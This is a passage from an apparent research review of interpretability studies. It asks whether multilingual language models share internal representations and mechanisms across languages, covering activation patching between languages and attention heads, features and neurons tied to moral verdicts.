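The last result is hard to reconcile with the workshop paper, although different tasks and scoring may explain the conflict. Zhou and colleagues compare the direct copy with both a random control and an upper limit, so their negative result deserves more weight. However, their success rates are easy to misread, because they describe the patch as flipping the prediction but count any rise in an answer's probability as a success, even if another answer remains more likely. Random vectors are also a lenient control, because replacing one country with any other may make the original capital less likely and every other capital more likely, including the donor's. Testing rotated states from a third country would show how much of the effect is specific to the donor.

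Even with these reservations, the experiment shows that a successful transfer implies little about shared components. The English and German models share no components, yet each learned independently to arrange countries and capitals in a similar way. Inside a multilingual model, the copy works without any rotation, so the languages use the same format for nouns, and the later layers can use a noun's representation whichever language it came from. But different components could still have produced that representation in each language.

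### Grammar across 23 languages

Finding out whether languages rely on the same parts of a model requires removing some of those parts. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) did this for grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, and probes that detect each property in each of up to 23 languages. For each probe, they identified the 32 sparse features that most influenced its output. These sets overlapped by up to 50% between languages, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

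Brinkmann and colleagues then ablated every feature that appeared in the sets of at least two languages. In Llama 3, the probes' average accuracy fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it almost as far, to 64%. A small group of features evidently carries most of the grammatical information that the probes use in many languages.

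The experimenters had chosen these features for their influence on the probes, so the probes' failure doesn't show whether Llama 3 itself needs the features to write grammatical sentences. To investigate this, Brinkmann and colleagues set a single feature to an artificial value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the targeted property, for instance from present to past tense, and rarely affected the others. Some properties required changing more than one feature. The researchers also had to tune the values for each property and language. These values were often far beyond any that occur naturally, and they sometimes made the model produce nonsense.

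Brinkmann and colleagues also found features that strongly affected a probe without a similar effect on what the model wrote. The same could be true of the moral categories that Hu and colleagues' probes detected in English and Chinese. For example, a probe might easily detect a betrayal feature shared by both languages even if that feature has little effect on the model's verdict.

### Exchanging the operation, the word and the language

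Translating a noun requires little beyond recognising it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which the model also has to find a word's opposite. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, in English, French and Chinese for the opposite of "small". They used a learned dictionary of 30 million features to trace which features led to the answer, and then changed groups of them in the original model.

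The answer depends on an operation (finding an opposite), a word to apply it to, and a language to answer in. Lindsey and colleagues could change each of these and leave the other two alone:

- They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used.
- They replaced the features for small size with features for heat, again from an English prompt, and got the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
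- They replaced the features that detect the language of the prompt, and the model gave the same answer in the new language.

The first of these goes beyond the noun experiments because it suggests that several languages can share a procedure as well as the material it works on. But the synonym features had to be six times as strong as in the prompt they came from, and they took over only at about four times their normal strength. Features that strong put the model in a state it would not reach by itself, so the experiment shows that its French and Chinese processing can respond to the English features, but is weaker evidence of how much that processing ordinarily depends on them.

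The sharing was also incomplete. Of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only ten were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three. The common features for "large" often pushed more directly towards the English word, while French and Chinese answers relied more on additional features specific to those languages. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. The three prompts therefore show that such sharing can happen, but not how common it is.

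"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also compared the features active on whole paragraphs with those active on their French and Chinese translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, particularly between English and Chinese. This seems to conflict with Lim and colleagues' finding that larger models work more in language-specific states, but the two studies used different models and measures. A model's overall state can be strongly specific to Chinese even when many of its active features are also active in English. It is too early to say whether larger models share more or less between languages.

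### From a noun to a verdict

Asking for an opposite resembles asking for a moral judgment in that both apply an operation to some material. In the paternity case, the operation would be to decide whether the parents' conduct is acceptable, and the material would be the whole story. But "small" is one word with an agreed opposite, while the story is spread over perhaps 200 tokens, and no single position necessarily contains all of it. The verdict also depends on the relative weight of the girlfriend's addiction, the couple's six months together, and the parents' money. A model could represent each of these facts identically in two languages and still combine them differently.

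A shared code for nouns is compatible with all four accounts of how a model reaches its verdicts. Even a model that judges separately in each language could map the English and Chinese words for "parents" and "test" to the same representations, then process them with different components. The evidence makes one version of language-dependent readings less plausible, in which the evaluator receives different representations of even the most ordinary things in the two languages. It is only weak evidence against the version in which the difference lies in words like "family" or "duty". Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only very simple concepts, and give "Waldeinsamkeit", a German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods, as an example of what they left out. MIT's *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data*, an article on related experiments, also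 warns that culturally specific knowledge may not carry over between languages. Much moral vocabulary is probably more like these culturally specific concepts than like simple nouns such as "lemon".

A successful transfer is also unusually easy to recognise with nouns. There are thousands of possible words, so a damaged run will almost never produce the Chinese for "book" by chance, and when that word appears, it must have come from the copied state. A verdict has only two values, so a copy that merely disturbs the run can still turn "acceptable" into "wrong". A test on moral verdicts therefore depends much more on the comparison with a shuffled donor.

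## Patching answers between languages

Judging a moral case is more like answering a question about a passage than translating "lemon", because the model has to combine information from many tokens and then choose between options. Qian and Scherrer copied hidden states between languages while models translated sentences and answered reading questions. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues copied them in *Can you map it to English?* (2026), using reading questions, story endings, and everyday causes and effects. Both studies use items that a model gets right in one language and wrong in another, so a successful patch corrects the wrong answer.

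### Four kinds of donor

Qian and Scherrer took their items from collections that contain the same text in many languages. For translation, they kept a sentence if Gemma-3-4b translated it well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to English. For reading, they used Belebele, a set of four-option questions about short passages, and kept a question if the model answered it correctly in one language and wrongly in another. This gave them 22 pairs of translation directions, and 943 reading questions across nine pairs of languages.

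Qian and Scherrer copied the hidden state of the last token from the successful run (the donor) into the failing run (the recipient), one layer at a time. Every prompt for a task ends in the same way, for example with "Answer:", so the last token has the same role in both runs.

If the output improves, the donor state may have supplied the item's content, a signal to write in a certain language, or general information about how to do the task. Qian and Scherrer compared four donors to distinguish between these explanations.

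| Donor | What enters the recipient run | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | The state from the same item in the successful language | Nothing by itself, since this state may carry content, language and task information together |
| Shuffled | The state from a different item in the successful language | If it works as well as the matched donor, the effect does not depend on the item's content |
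| Mean | The average of all donor states, rescaled to normal length | If it works, no single item is responsible; the rescaling means that a failure can't come from averaging having shrunk the vector |
| Mean difference | The average donor state minus the average recipient state, added to the recipient's own state | If it works, a single direction is enough, and the recipient did not have to lose its own information |

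The choice of translation pairs also helps separate changes in content from changes in output language. In seven pairs, both directions have the same output language, so a patch can improve the content but can't switch the language. In nine others, both directions start from the same sentence, so a patch can mainly change the output language. In the remaining six, the two directions differ in both starting sentence and output language.

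### English first, then content, then the final language

In six of the translation pairs, the donor run produced English and the recipient run was meant to produce another language. Qian and Scherrer scored the patched output from 0 to 100 by how many sequences of characters and words it shared with a correct English translation. Patches before layer 15 changed almost nothing. Between layers 15 and 16, the gain rose from 8.0 to 28.5 points with a matched donor and from 7.8 to 28.5 with a shuffled donor. The mean and the mean difference raised the score at least as much.

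At this depth, a state copied from an unrelated sentence therefore switches the output to English as effectively as one from the right sentence. The score also shows that the recipient run keeps translating its own sentence, because otherwise the output would not come closer to the correct English version.

The sentence's content appears in the patched state one layer later, at layer 17. In the seven pairs with a common output language, matched and shuffled donors barely differed at layer 16. At layer 17, matched donors improved the translation by 1.8 points, while shuffled donors made it 2.4 points worse. We would expect this harm if the state carries content, since shuffled donors come from the wrong sentence.

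Switching the output to a language other than English mostly required patches at layers 22 to 24, and it often failed. At best, 44% of outputs switched from Khmer to Chinese, 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish, and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. The best rates for switching to English were 68% to 94%.

The reading task can show only the arrival of content, because the answer is a letter from A to D in every language. With matched donors, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. It levelled off at 0.26 with shuffled donors and at 0.24 with the mean. Between the same two layers, the share of questions on which the patched and successful runs gave the same answer rose from 0.30 to 0.80 with matched donors, but stayed at 0.28 with shuffled donors.

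Qian and Scherrer selected questions that the recipient run got wrong, so any disturbance that makes the model guess will raise accuracy towards 0.25. The accuracy of 0.22 is therefore not a sign that some content had already arrived. Without a patch, accuracy was 0.10 instead of zero, probably because the patching software rounds numbers differently from the software that selected the questions. If so, about one question in ten was so close to a tie that rounding could change the answer.

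These results do not depend on English donors. English is the successful language in only three of the nine reading pairs, which cover 373 of the 943 questions. The other donors were in Chinese, Hindi, Russian or Swedish. Even if every English donor had produced a correct answer, the rest would have needed to succeed about 52% of the time for overall accuracy to reach 0.71, which is twice the rate of guessing.

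Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiments on two more models and found the same order at different depths.

| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Final language | Reading accuracy after a patch at the last layer, matched / shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 | 0.87 / 0.27 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 | 0.99 / 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 | 0.98 / 0.23 |

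The first two stages are harder to separate in Llama, where the switch to English builds up gradually over layers 10 to 13. All three models are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or refuse requests. The models people ask for moral advice have had this additional training, which could change how they reach a verdict.

### Effects that sparse features miss

Qian and Scherrer also tried to use sparse features to switch the output to English. In Gemma, the 50 most relevant features accounted for 80% of the direction towards English at layer 13, but only 48% at layer 15 and 54% at layer 16, where the direction has its effect. Copying a matched state produced English in 76% to 97% of outputs, whereas adding and removing the features they had identified produced it in only 0% to 5%, even at four times the normal strength.

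The result was the reverse for closely related languages. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features accounted for 91% to 95% of the difference between languages such as Swedish and Nynorsk, yet changing the selected features did not change the output language. Patching in a full matched state switched the language of only 6% or 7% of outputs, compared with 0% to 3% without a patch, so the model may determine the output language at tokens other than the last one.

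If moral directions resemble the direction towards English, a search through sparse features could miss one that strongly affects the verdict. The search also depends on how well the features reproduce the model's hidden state. Gemma's features reproduced 90% to 96% of it at the layers studied, but Llama's reproduced only 26% to 55%, too little for Qian and Scherrer to run the test on that model.

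### Correcting wrong answers with English states

Ravisankar and colleagues began with a correlation. They wanted to know whether a model is more likely to answer correctly in another language when its hidden states resemble those for the English version, and they devised the Discriminative Alignment Index (DALI) to measure this for each question. The model reads the question's text followed by each possible answer, in both languages. In their example, the English versions are "I am a cat. Meow!" and "I am a cat. Woof!", and there are two French equivalents. At a given layer, the index is 1 if translations resemble each other more than mismatched versions do, and 0 otherwise:

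DALI = 1 if S(text + answer i in English, text + answer i in French) > S(text + answer i in English, text + answer j in French) for all i ≠ j

S is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. With only two possible answers, an item can pass this test by luck. A stricter version also requires the translations to resemble each other more than the two answers within one language do. On Hindi stories, 92.9% of items passed the basic test at layer 14 and 64.9% passed the stricter one.

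Ravisankar and colleagues applied the index to 24 languages, three tasks and three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, they compared questions the model answered correctly in both languages with questions it answered correctly only in English. Alignment was higher for the first group in 30 of 33 comparisons across two versions of DALI and a related measure. Only eight of the differences were statistically significant, so the association, though fairly consistent, is weak.

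A low score could also mean that a sentence is far from a space shared by many languages, not just from English. In *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026) found that languages close to English inside a model also tend to be close to other languages, with correlations above 0.8 for most of the measures they tried on Qwen3-14B. However, they favour the view that models work through English, because alignment with English predicts translation quality at least as well as alignment between the two languages being translated.

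For the causal test, Ravisankar and colleagues patched states from English runs into Llama 3.1 8B runs that had given a wrong answer in another language. They covered seven languages in the reading task and two in each of the other tasks. Their prompts end with "Answer:" and a space. They patched either the final space token or the colon before it.

Llama answered 148 reading questions correctly in English and wrongly in Italian. Patches at the space corrected few of these answers up to layer 15, many more from layer 16, and almost all at the last layer. The last-layer result is trivial, because the last token's state at that layer determines the output. Patches at the colon worked best in the middle layers. Their success rate rose suddenly at layer 14, where they corrected 68.9% of the answers. They lost their effect in the late layers, where the last token already contained the information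 needed for the answer. Qian and Scherrer also patched the colon and likewise found that content arrives at layer 14 in this model.

As a control, Ravisankar and colleagues used an unrelated English question with the same correct letter. If the patch transferred only the letter, this donor would correct as many answers as the matched donor. At the colon in layer 14, it corrected about 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing and 41 percentage points below the matched donor. The other languages showed similar gaps in a few middle layers. At many other layers, the control did as well as the matched donor.

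### A letter, a choice or the reasoning behind it

A late patch can correct an answer without transferring any understanding of the question. In one of Ravisankar and colleagues' Hindi stories, a medical student fails a test by one point and keeps studying hard. Llama wrongly chose the ending in which she gives up, and patching in the English state corrected the answer only at layer 30 of 32. By that layer, the English state probably already contained the answer letter, which the Hindi run only had to output.

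Experiments in English show how this happens. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) gave a model the same question twice with the options reordered, so that the correct answer was A in one run and B in the other. They copied the last token's state from one run (the donor) into the other (the recipient). In the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct, patches from layer 24 onwards made the recipient give the donor's letter, even though that letter belonged to a wrong option in the recipient's list. The copied state specified a letter or a place in the list, which the model used regardless of what the options said.

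Models appear to choose an option before they choose its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes to predict a model's answer from its hidden states. Soon after the last option, a probe could identify which option the model would choose. When they reassigned the letters without moving the options, this probe still identified the chosen option, while probes near the end of the prompt identified the new letter. Copying only the part of the state that the probe reads had almost no effect just after the options, but a strong effect at the last token before the answer.

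Shuffled donors cannot separate these stages, because they have the right letter only about a quarter of the time. A patch that transferred only a letter would therefore produce high accuracy with matched donors and about 0.25 with shuffled ones, which is the pattern Qian and Scherrer found. Their translation results make it more likely that richer content arrives at layer 17, since translation involves no letters, but the reading figures alone do not show this.

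The control with the same letter is stronger, and it also keeps the position of the correct option constant, because A always comes first. But it doesn't rule out that the English state already contains the chosen answer in a form other than a letter. For example, in a Belebele question about how people usually fence, the correct option is "In a duel format". The English state may contain the idea of a duel, which would leave the Italian run only to find the matching Italian words and give the letter next to them. The model would then have compared the passage with the options entirely in English.

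One way around this problem is to strengthen or disable parts of the recipient run without importing anything. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bridge Routing Heads* with two-step factual questions, such as naming the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's home country. The model has to get from Laver to Australia, then to Canberra. They looked for attention heads that carry the intermediate result into the answer in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. In Llama 3.1 70B, all five languages shared 70 such heads, and each language other than English had 8 to 31 more. In Qwen 2.5 72B, they shared 42, and each language other than English had 28 to 87 more.

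Kim and colleagues then doubled the output of the common heads on questions that a model had answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. This corrected 37% to 52% of Llama's wrong answers, depending on the language, compared with about 10% when they doubled random heads. In Qwen, it corrected 12% to 35%, compared with about 5% for random heads. The intervention copied nothing from an English run, so it cannot have transferred the English answer. The run in the other language evidently already had most of what it needed to answer correctly, and strengthening components that it shares with English was often enough. It is unclear why this helps, because the common heads' outputs were about as large in failing runs as in successful ones.

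Ablation showed that the languages also rely on parts of their own. In Llama, disabling the common heads divided the typical probability of the right answer by five to eight, while disabling a language's additional heads lowered it by 8% to 28%. The gap was smaller in Qwen, where the drops were 57% to 68% for the common heads and 39% to 61% for the additional ones. However, the clean division into two groups is partly a product of the method, because Kim and colleagues first set aside the heads that ranked highly in all five languages and then looked for additional ones among the rest, so the groups could not overlap. Disabling the Korean heads during a Spanish question would be a better test of whether they are specific to Korean.

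### When neither answer is wrong

In the reading experiments, an answer key determines which run is the donor, and the patch succeeds if it corrects a mistake. The paternity case has no answer key, so a patch that changed the Chinese verdict to the English one would not show that the Chinese verdict was wrong. Copying the Chinese state into the English run would be just as legitimate, and an experimenter who patched only from English into Chinese would be treating English as the standard.

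Even in medicine, people disagree about whether answers should match across languages. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) reports that 57% of the American medical professionals surveyed preferred adapted answers to consistent ones, compared with 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. Some moral tests have an answer key, but the key can vary with the language, as in the UniMoral dilemmas that Farid and colleagues used. A patch that made a model's Hindi verdicts match its English ones could therefore lower the model's score even if it worked as the experimenter intended.

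Patching may also be less likely to change the recipient's answer in a moral case. A model that answers a Hindi reading question wrongly may have failed to work out the passage, so its own state does little to counteract the donor's. A model that sides with the parents in Chinese may have understood the story and reached a firm verdict, and the attention heads above the patch still attend to the Chinese text. Correction rates for reading questions could then overstate how easily patching changes a verdict, or understate it if most moral disagreements between languages are near ties. Measuring how strongly the recipient preferred its original answer would help distinguish these cases.

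Patching could also correct errors if the model used a separate procedure for each language, because a state patched in from the English run could bypass a weaker Italian procedure and supply the right answer. Ravisankar and colleagues tested only questions the model got wrong in Italian, so their experiment reveals little about cases where Italian processing works well.

A closer parallel to moving a verdict would use reading questions that the model gets wrong in English and right in Italian. If the English state made the Italian answer wrong, the patch would be transferring English answers whether or not they were correct. Qian and Scherrer's figures provide little evidence of this. At layer 17, patched runs agreed with the donor's answer on 80% of questions but were correct on only 71%, so they shared a wrong answer with the donor on at least 9%. But the gap was almost as large at layer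 16 (30% and 22%), before any content had arrived, so the two runs probably made most of those mistakes independently.

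## Which parts of a model produce a moral verdict

An experimenter has to find a part of the model that affects moral verdicts in English, and work out what it does, before testing whether verdicts in Chinese depend on it too. If that part also helps the model judge whether a shortcut is risky or a mural is ugly, removing it could weaken moral verdicts in both languages, but this would not show that they share anything specific to morality.

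Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, searched 14 open-weight models for the parts that produce a moral verdict. One of their examples is "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might complete with "justified" or "wrong". An attention head that shifts the answer might respond to moral content, such as theft and suffering. It might instead help the model judge conduct by any norm, including norms of politeness or common sense. Or it might just respond to the word "morally".

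These possibilities lead to different predictions. Heads that respond to moral content should affect the model's judgment more for theft than for rudeness, whether or not the prompt contains "morally". Heads that respond to norms in general should affect it equally for theft and rudeness, but less for the quality of a harvest. Heads that respond to the word "morally" should have much less effect when it is missing, whatever the phrase is about.

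### Phrases about cruelty, manners and hedges

Testing these predictions requires both moral and non-moral minimal pairs. Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short English phrases that differ by one to three tokens, with one phrase better than the other.

| Standard | Example (better / worse) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground | 80 |
| Prudence | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip | 37 |
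| Etiquette | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party | 22 |
| Aesthetics | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion | 24 |
| Evidence | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it | 24 |
| None (descriptive) | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought | 40 |

Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing which group each pair belonged to, and the researchers kept the 227 pairs on which at least four annotators saw the intended contrast. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators' moral ratings averaged 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms.

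Whether an attention head appears specific to morality depends heavily on what the moral pairs are compared with. In an earlier search, Liga and colleagues compared them with neutral pairs about things like the weather in Paris, and 442 of the 512 heads in the smallest Llama model had a significantly larger effect on the moral pairs. When they instead used pairs about other norms, with the same surrounding wording, the average effect was almost the same for the moral pairs as for the others.

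### Copying one head at a time

The 14 models are seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. Every prompt opens with the same two sentences, which call a sunny day good and a flat tire bad, followed by the phrase and then "is morally" or just "is". The opening sentences make the model more likely to continue with a word of praise or blame. Without them, it would seldom do so after just "is".

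The score S is the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable" and "good", minus that of 14 negative ones. A model's preference on a pair is the score of the better version minus the score of the worse one. To measure a head's contribution, the researchers ran the worse version with that head's output copied from the better version:

effect of a head = S(worse version with the copied output) − S(worse version)

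share of a head = |effect of the head| ÷ sum of |effects| over all heads

They used shares because some pairs increase the effects of all heads at once. A head therefore stands out only if its share is larger than those of other heads on the same pair.

The main test used ten heads per model, which the researchers had picked earlier using 73 other moral pairs. They divided these heads' combined share on the new moral pairs by their combined share on the pairs about other norms. Averaged over the 14 models, the ratio was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 when it did not (0.84 to 0.96). The ten heads contribute about as much when a model judges a hacked hedge or an unchecked statistic as when it judges cruelty to a child.

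The heads do not depend on the word "morally" either, because without it they still had four to five times the share of ten random heads. They attend to much the same parts of the prompt on moral and other pairs, mainly the end and the words that differ between the two versions. Their direct contribution to the answer is small, so they must affect it mostly through later parts of the model.

These heads may have been the wrong ones to test, because the researchers had picked them by comparison with neutral phrases. They therefore repeated the selection on half of the new moral pairs and tested the chosen heads on the other half. The ratio was 1.04 with "morally" and 0.99 without it. They also searched for heads whose share on moral pairs most exceeded their share on the others. On fresh pairs, these heads favoured moral content by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7, depending on the model and prompt.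 This preference is not unusual, since the same search for heads that separate one two-norm group from another, such as prudence and etiquette from aesthetics and evidence, also gave factors of up to 1.7. A specifically moral process could still exist in the feed-forward networks, or be spread too thinly over many heads for this method to detect.

### Running the models without these heads

Liga and colleagues also ablated the ten heads by replacing each head's output with its average over all prompts. The table shows how much of the preference for the better version disappeared in a typical model. The figures are comparable between columns but not always between rows, because the researchers scored some prompts differently.

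| Prompt | Moral pairs | Pairs about other norms |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentences, then "… is morally" | 23% | 28% |
| Opening sentences, then "… is" | 18% | 21% |
| "… is" alone | 24% | 22% |
| "… is socially" | 37% | 35% |
| A question asking whether the phrase is good or bad | 30% | 35% |
| A choice between the two versions, labelled A and B | 24% | 21% |

The models seem to rely on these heads about equally for moral and other verdicts. The researchers also used 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, an existing collection in which half of the acts are acceptable and half are not. The difference between the scores of acceptable and unacceptable acts shrank by 37% to 39% without the ten heads, compared with 1% to 3% without ten random heads. This makes it unlikely that the result comes from a quirk of the phrases the researchers wrote themselves.

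Most of the preference remains, so these heads are only part of what produces a verdict. If backup heads take over, the percentages understate how much these heads normally contribute.

The choice between A and B is a partial exception. Removing the ten heads had a larger effect than removing any of the 20 random sets in only six of the 14 models for moral pairs and seven for other pairs, and in two models removing them strengthened the preference. Moral verdicts given as letters might therefore depend on different heads from verdicts given as words such as "wrong". Several of the experiments on copying answers between languages also used letters.

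### Winning and losing a raffle

The descriptive pairs in the main test are all about things, such as a harvest. The ten heads accounted for about a fifth less of the total effect on these pairs than on the pairs about non-moral norms. That would fit heads that specialise in judging conduct, but the phrases about conduct are also the only ones that involve a person.

To separate the two explanations, Liga and colleagues wrote 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to someone whose conduct is not in question, such as winning or losing a raffle at a village fair. Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads had the same share on these pairs as on the pairs about non-moral norms (a ratio of 1.00). With "morally", their share was about halfway between their shares on the pairs about non-moral norms and the pairs about things.

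At least half of the apparent specialisation in norms therefore comes from the presence of a person. This test provides weaker evidence than the main one, because the researchers designed it after seeing the first results and used language models instead of the annotators to check the pairs. But it suggests that even "judging conduct" is too narrow a description of these heads. They seem to contribute to evaluation in general, and somewhat more when the phrase is about a person.

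Other parts of the models follow the same pattern. The researchers calculated the average difference between the hidden states for the better and worse versions of the non-moral norm pairs. Adding this direction at the last token, three quarters of the way through each model, made all 14 models rate moral acts, other conduct and mere things more favourably. Many neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward networks, also responded similarly to moral and non-moral faults.

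### Features that follow the word "morally"

The sparse features, by contrast, responded strongly to the last word of the prompts in the new pairs. Liga and colleagues had 14 learned dictionaries for seven of the models, and had earlier found features in each that separated moral from neutral prompts. When a phrase about a harvest ended in "is morally", these features were 70% to 99% as active as on moral phrases with the same ending. When a moral phrase ended in "is", their activity fell to between 1% and 33% of its usual level.

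They were about half as active after "socially" and a third as active after "logically". They hardly responded when the prompt began with "Morally speaking" and ended in "is". Someone who looked only at the examples that activated them most might well label them "moral judgment", but they mostly detect a word at a particular place in the prompt.

If a feature is active both in English prompts that end with "morally" and in Chinese prompts with the equivalent word, the two languages may share only a representation of that word. The same doubt applies to the probes that Hu and colleagues moved between English and Chinese.

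When the prompt contained "morally", 13 of the 14 dictionaries also reproduced the difference between the better and worse versions less accurately, on average, than a guess of no difference would have.

### Knowing that a matter is moral

The models can nevertheless tell moral matters from others. Liga and colleagues showed them five examples, then had them complete each phrase with "is a matter of" and one of five standards, such as "morality", "safety" or "manners". The models agreed with the annotators on 81% to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% for guessing. They could even distinguish phrases that share nearly all their words, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, which is a moral matter, and driving off without fastening your own, which is mainly imprudent.

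The verdict depends only slightly on this knowledge. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers estimated which direction in the hidden state makes the model more likely to produce moral category words. Removing this direction, or swapping it for the direction of another standard, weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2% to 11%. In seven of the eight models, the preference on other pairs fell by less or not at all. So part of how these models reach a verdict is specifically moral, but that part contributes a few per cent, compared with about a fifth from the ten general heads.

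Comparing neurons suggests that the moral component is even smaller. The researchers chose neurons that respond differently to moral pairs than to other pairs, and replaced each neuron's output with its average. In four Llama models, this weakened moral verdicts by 5% to 9% and left other verdicts almost unchanged. On the pairs like the two seatbelts, however, it weakened moral and other verdicts about equally. The neurons seem to respond more to the situation, such as a car journey without a seatbelt, than to whether the danger is to someone else.

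If this holds in other languages, a finding that a model uses the same representation of moral categories in English and Chinese is only weak evidence that it uses the same process to reach a verdict in both.

### Directions that change questionnaire answers

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to conflict with findings from smaller models. It computed directions for the five moral foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using about 200 short scenarios for each foundation and a similar number about breaches of social convention. The care direction, for example, contrasts scenarios about care with scenarios from other categories.

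They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, each direction separated posts about its own foundation from the rest better than chance at the best layer. Some separations were weak, with a reported lower limit of 0.55 AUC. At that limit, a post about the foundation would score higher than another post about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

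Yu and colleagues then added each direction while the models answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how far someone endorses moral foundations such as care or loyalty. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers moved up or down roughly in proportion to how strongly the direction was added. In the four models where they tried it, steering with ten related sparse features usually worked at least as well. The directions also shifted answers about general values and political ideology.

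This shows that the directions influence what a model endorses. The finding is compatible with the evidence for general evaluation heads, because endorsing a concern differs from judging an act. A model might rate loyalty as more important and still give the same verdict on any particular betrayal. The care direction could also make the topic of care more prominent, or simply make the model more likely to agree. A rise in the care score would be evidence of an effect specific to care only if the scores for the other foundations rose less.

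The size of the effect depended heavily on whether a model had been trained to follow instructions. This training made Llama-3.1-8B more than three times as responsive and Mistral-7B about twenty times as responsive, but it made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive. *Decoded but Unused* (2026) reports that a base model's hidden states showed whether a prompt described an action sympathetically, but that this information affected the model's judgment only after instruction tuning.

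Each head's share of the work changed much less between the base and instruction-tuned models that Liga and colleagues studied. They compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and the heads' shares on moral pairs correlated at 0.88 to 0.96 in six of the comparisons and at 0.78 in the other. Training may therefore change what influences a verdict while leaving much of the mechanism that produces it in place. But the instruction-tuned models in that experiment completed raw text instead of answering in a chat, so they may work differently when people ask them for moral advice.

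### Five neurons and an answer

If a few neurons controlled moral verdicts, it would be fairly simple to test whether languages share them. Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, seem to have found such neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used 284 minimal pairs, such as lying to save lives and lying to save face. For each pair, they looked at layers near the end of the model and chose the five neurons per layer that differed most between the two versions. They report that slightly changing these neurons' values at the last token flipped the model's stance on every pair, and that the opposite change reversed the effect.

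"Flipped" is misleading because the model already preferred a permissive answer on 253 of the 284 prompts. It appears to mean that the difference between the permissive and restrictive scores moved by more than a small threshold of about 0.04. The researchers had also tested each neuron's effect first and reversed the direction of the change if it pushed the wrong way, so the difference was already very likely to move in the intended direction.

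A change this late in the model may affect its choice of words more than any assessment of the act. The neutral controls were prompts such as "The capital of France is", and a small push towards "acceptable" would hardly change the answers to those. They can't show whether the same neurons would also make the model rate rudeness or a badly cut hedge as more acceptable. The later work with pairs about other norms makes it seem likely that they would.

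### Separating the question's wording from the verdict

Researchers can also mistake the effect of a question's wording for a moral process. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) tried to separate the kind of reasoning a question calls for from the verdict. In half of the prompts, Shi asked whether an action was acceptable given a certain rule, and in the other half, whether it was acceptable given its effects on those involved. Each half contained equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable actions. Shi trained probes on the hidden states of three models and obtained one direction for the type of question and another for whether the action was acceptable.

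The two directions were almost unrelated. In Qwen2.5-7B, positions along the first had a correlation of 0.90 with the type of question and 0.03 with acceptability. Along the second, the correlations were 0.02 and 0.86. But Shi measured these correlations on the training examples, in which the two properties were balanced, so a probe trained on one was unlikely to pick up the other. The correlations show that the model represents both properties, but they are weak evidence that it processes them separately.

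The first direction may also capture the wording of the questions more than a style of reasoning. On 32 new items with different phrasing, its probe identified the type of question 59% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple keyword search. Shi therefore claims only that the models are sensitive to how a moral question is posed.

The second direction has a different problem. Its probe matched the benchmark's labels on every test item, but the model's own answers matched them on only 61%, so the direction must track something correlated with the labels, which need not be the model's verdict. Adding the direction made the model judge acceptable actions more favourably when the question mentioned a rule and slightly less favourably when it mentioned effects, which is odd for a direction that is supposed to represent approval.

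The direction for the type of question also changed verdicts, about 2.3 times as much as two random directions did. In a small test with ten questions about rules, it raised the number of correct answers from four to seven. Removing either direction had almost no selective effect, so the models do not seem to depend on them. The type of question can therefore influence a verdict, but the experiment does not isolate the part of the model that produces one.

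### What a copied verdict would carry

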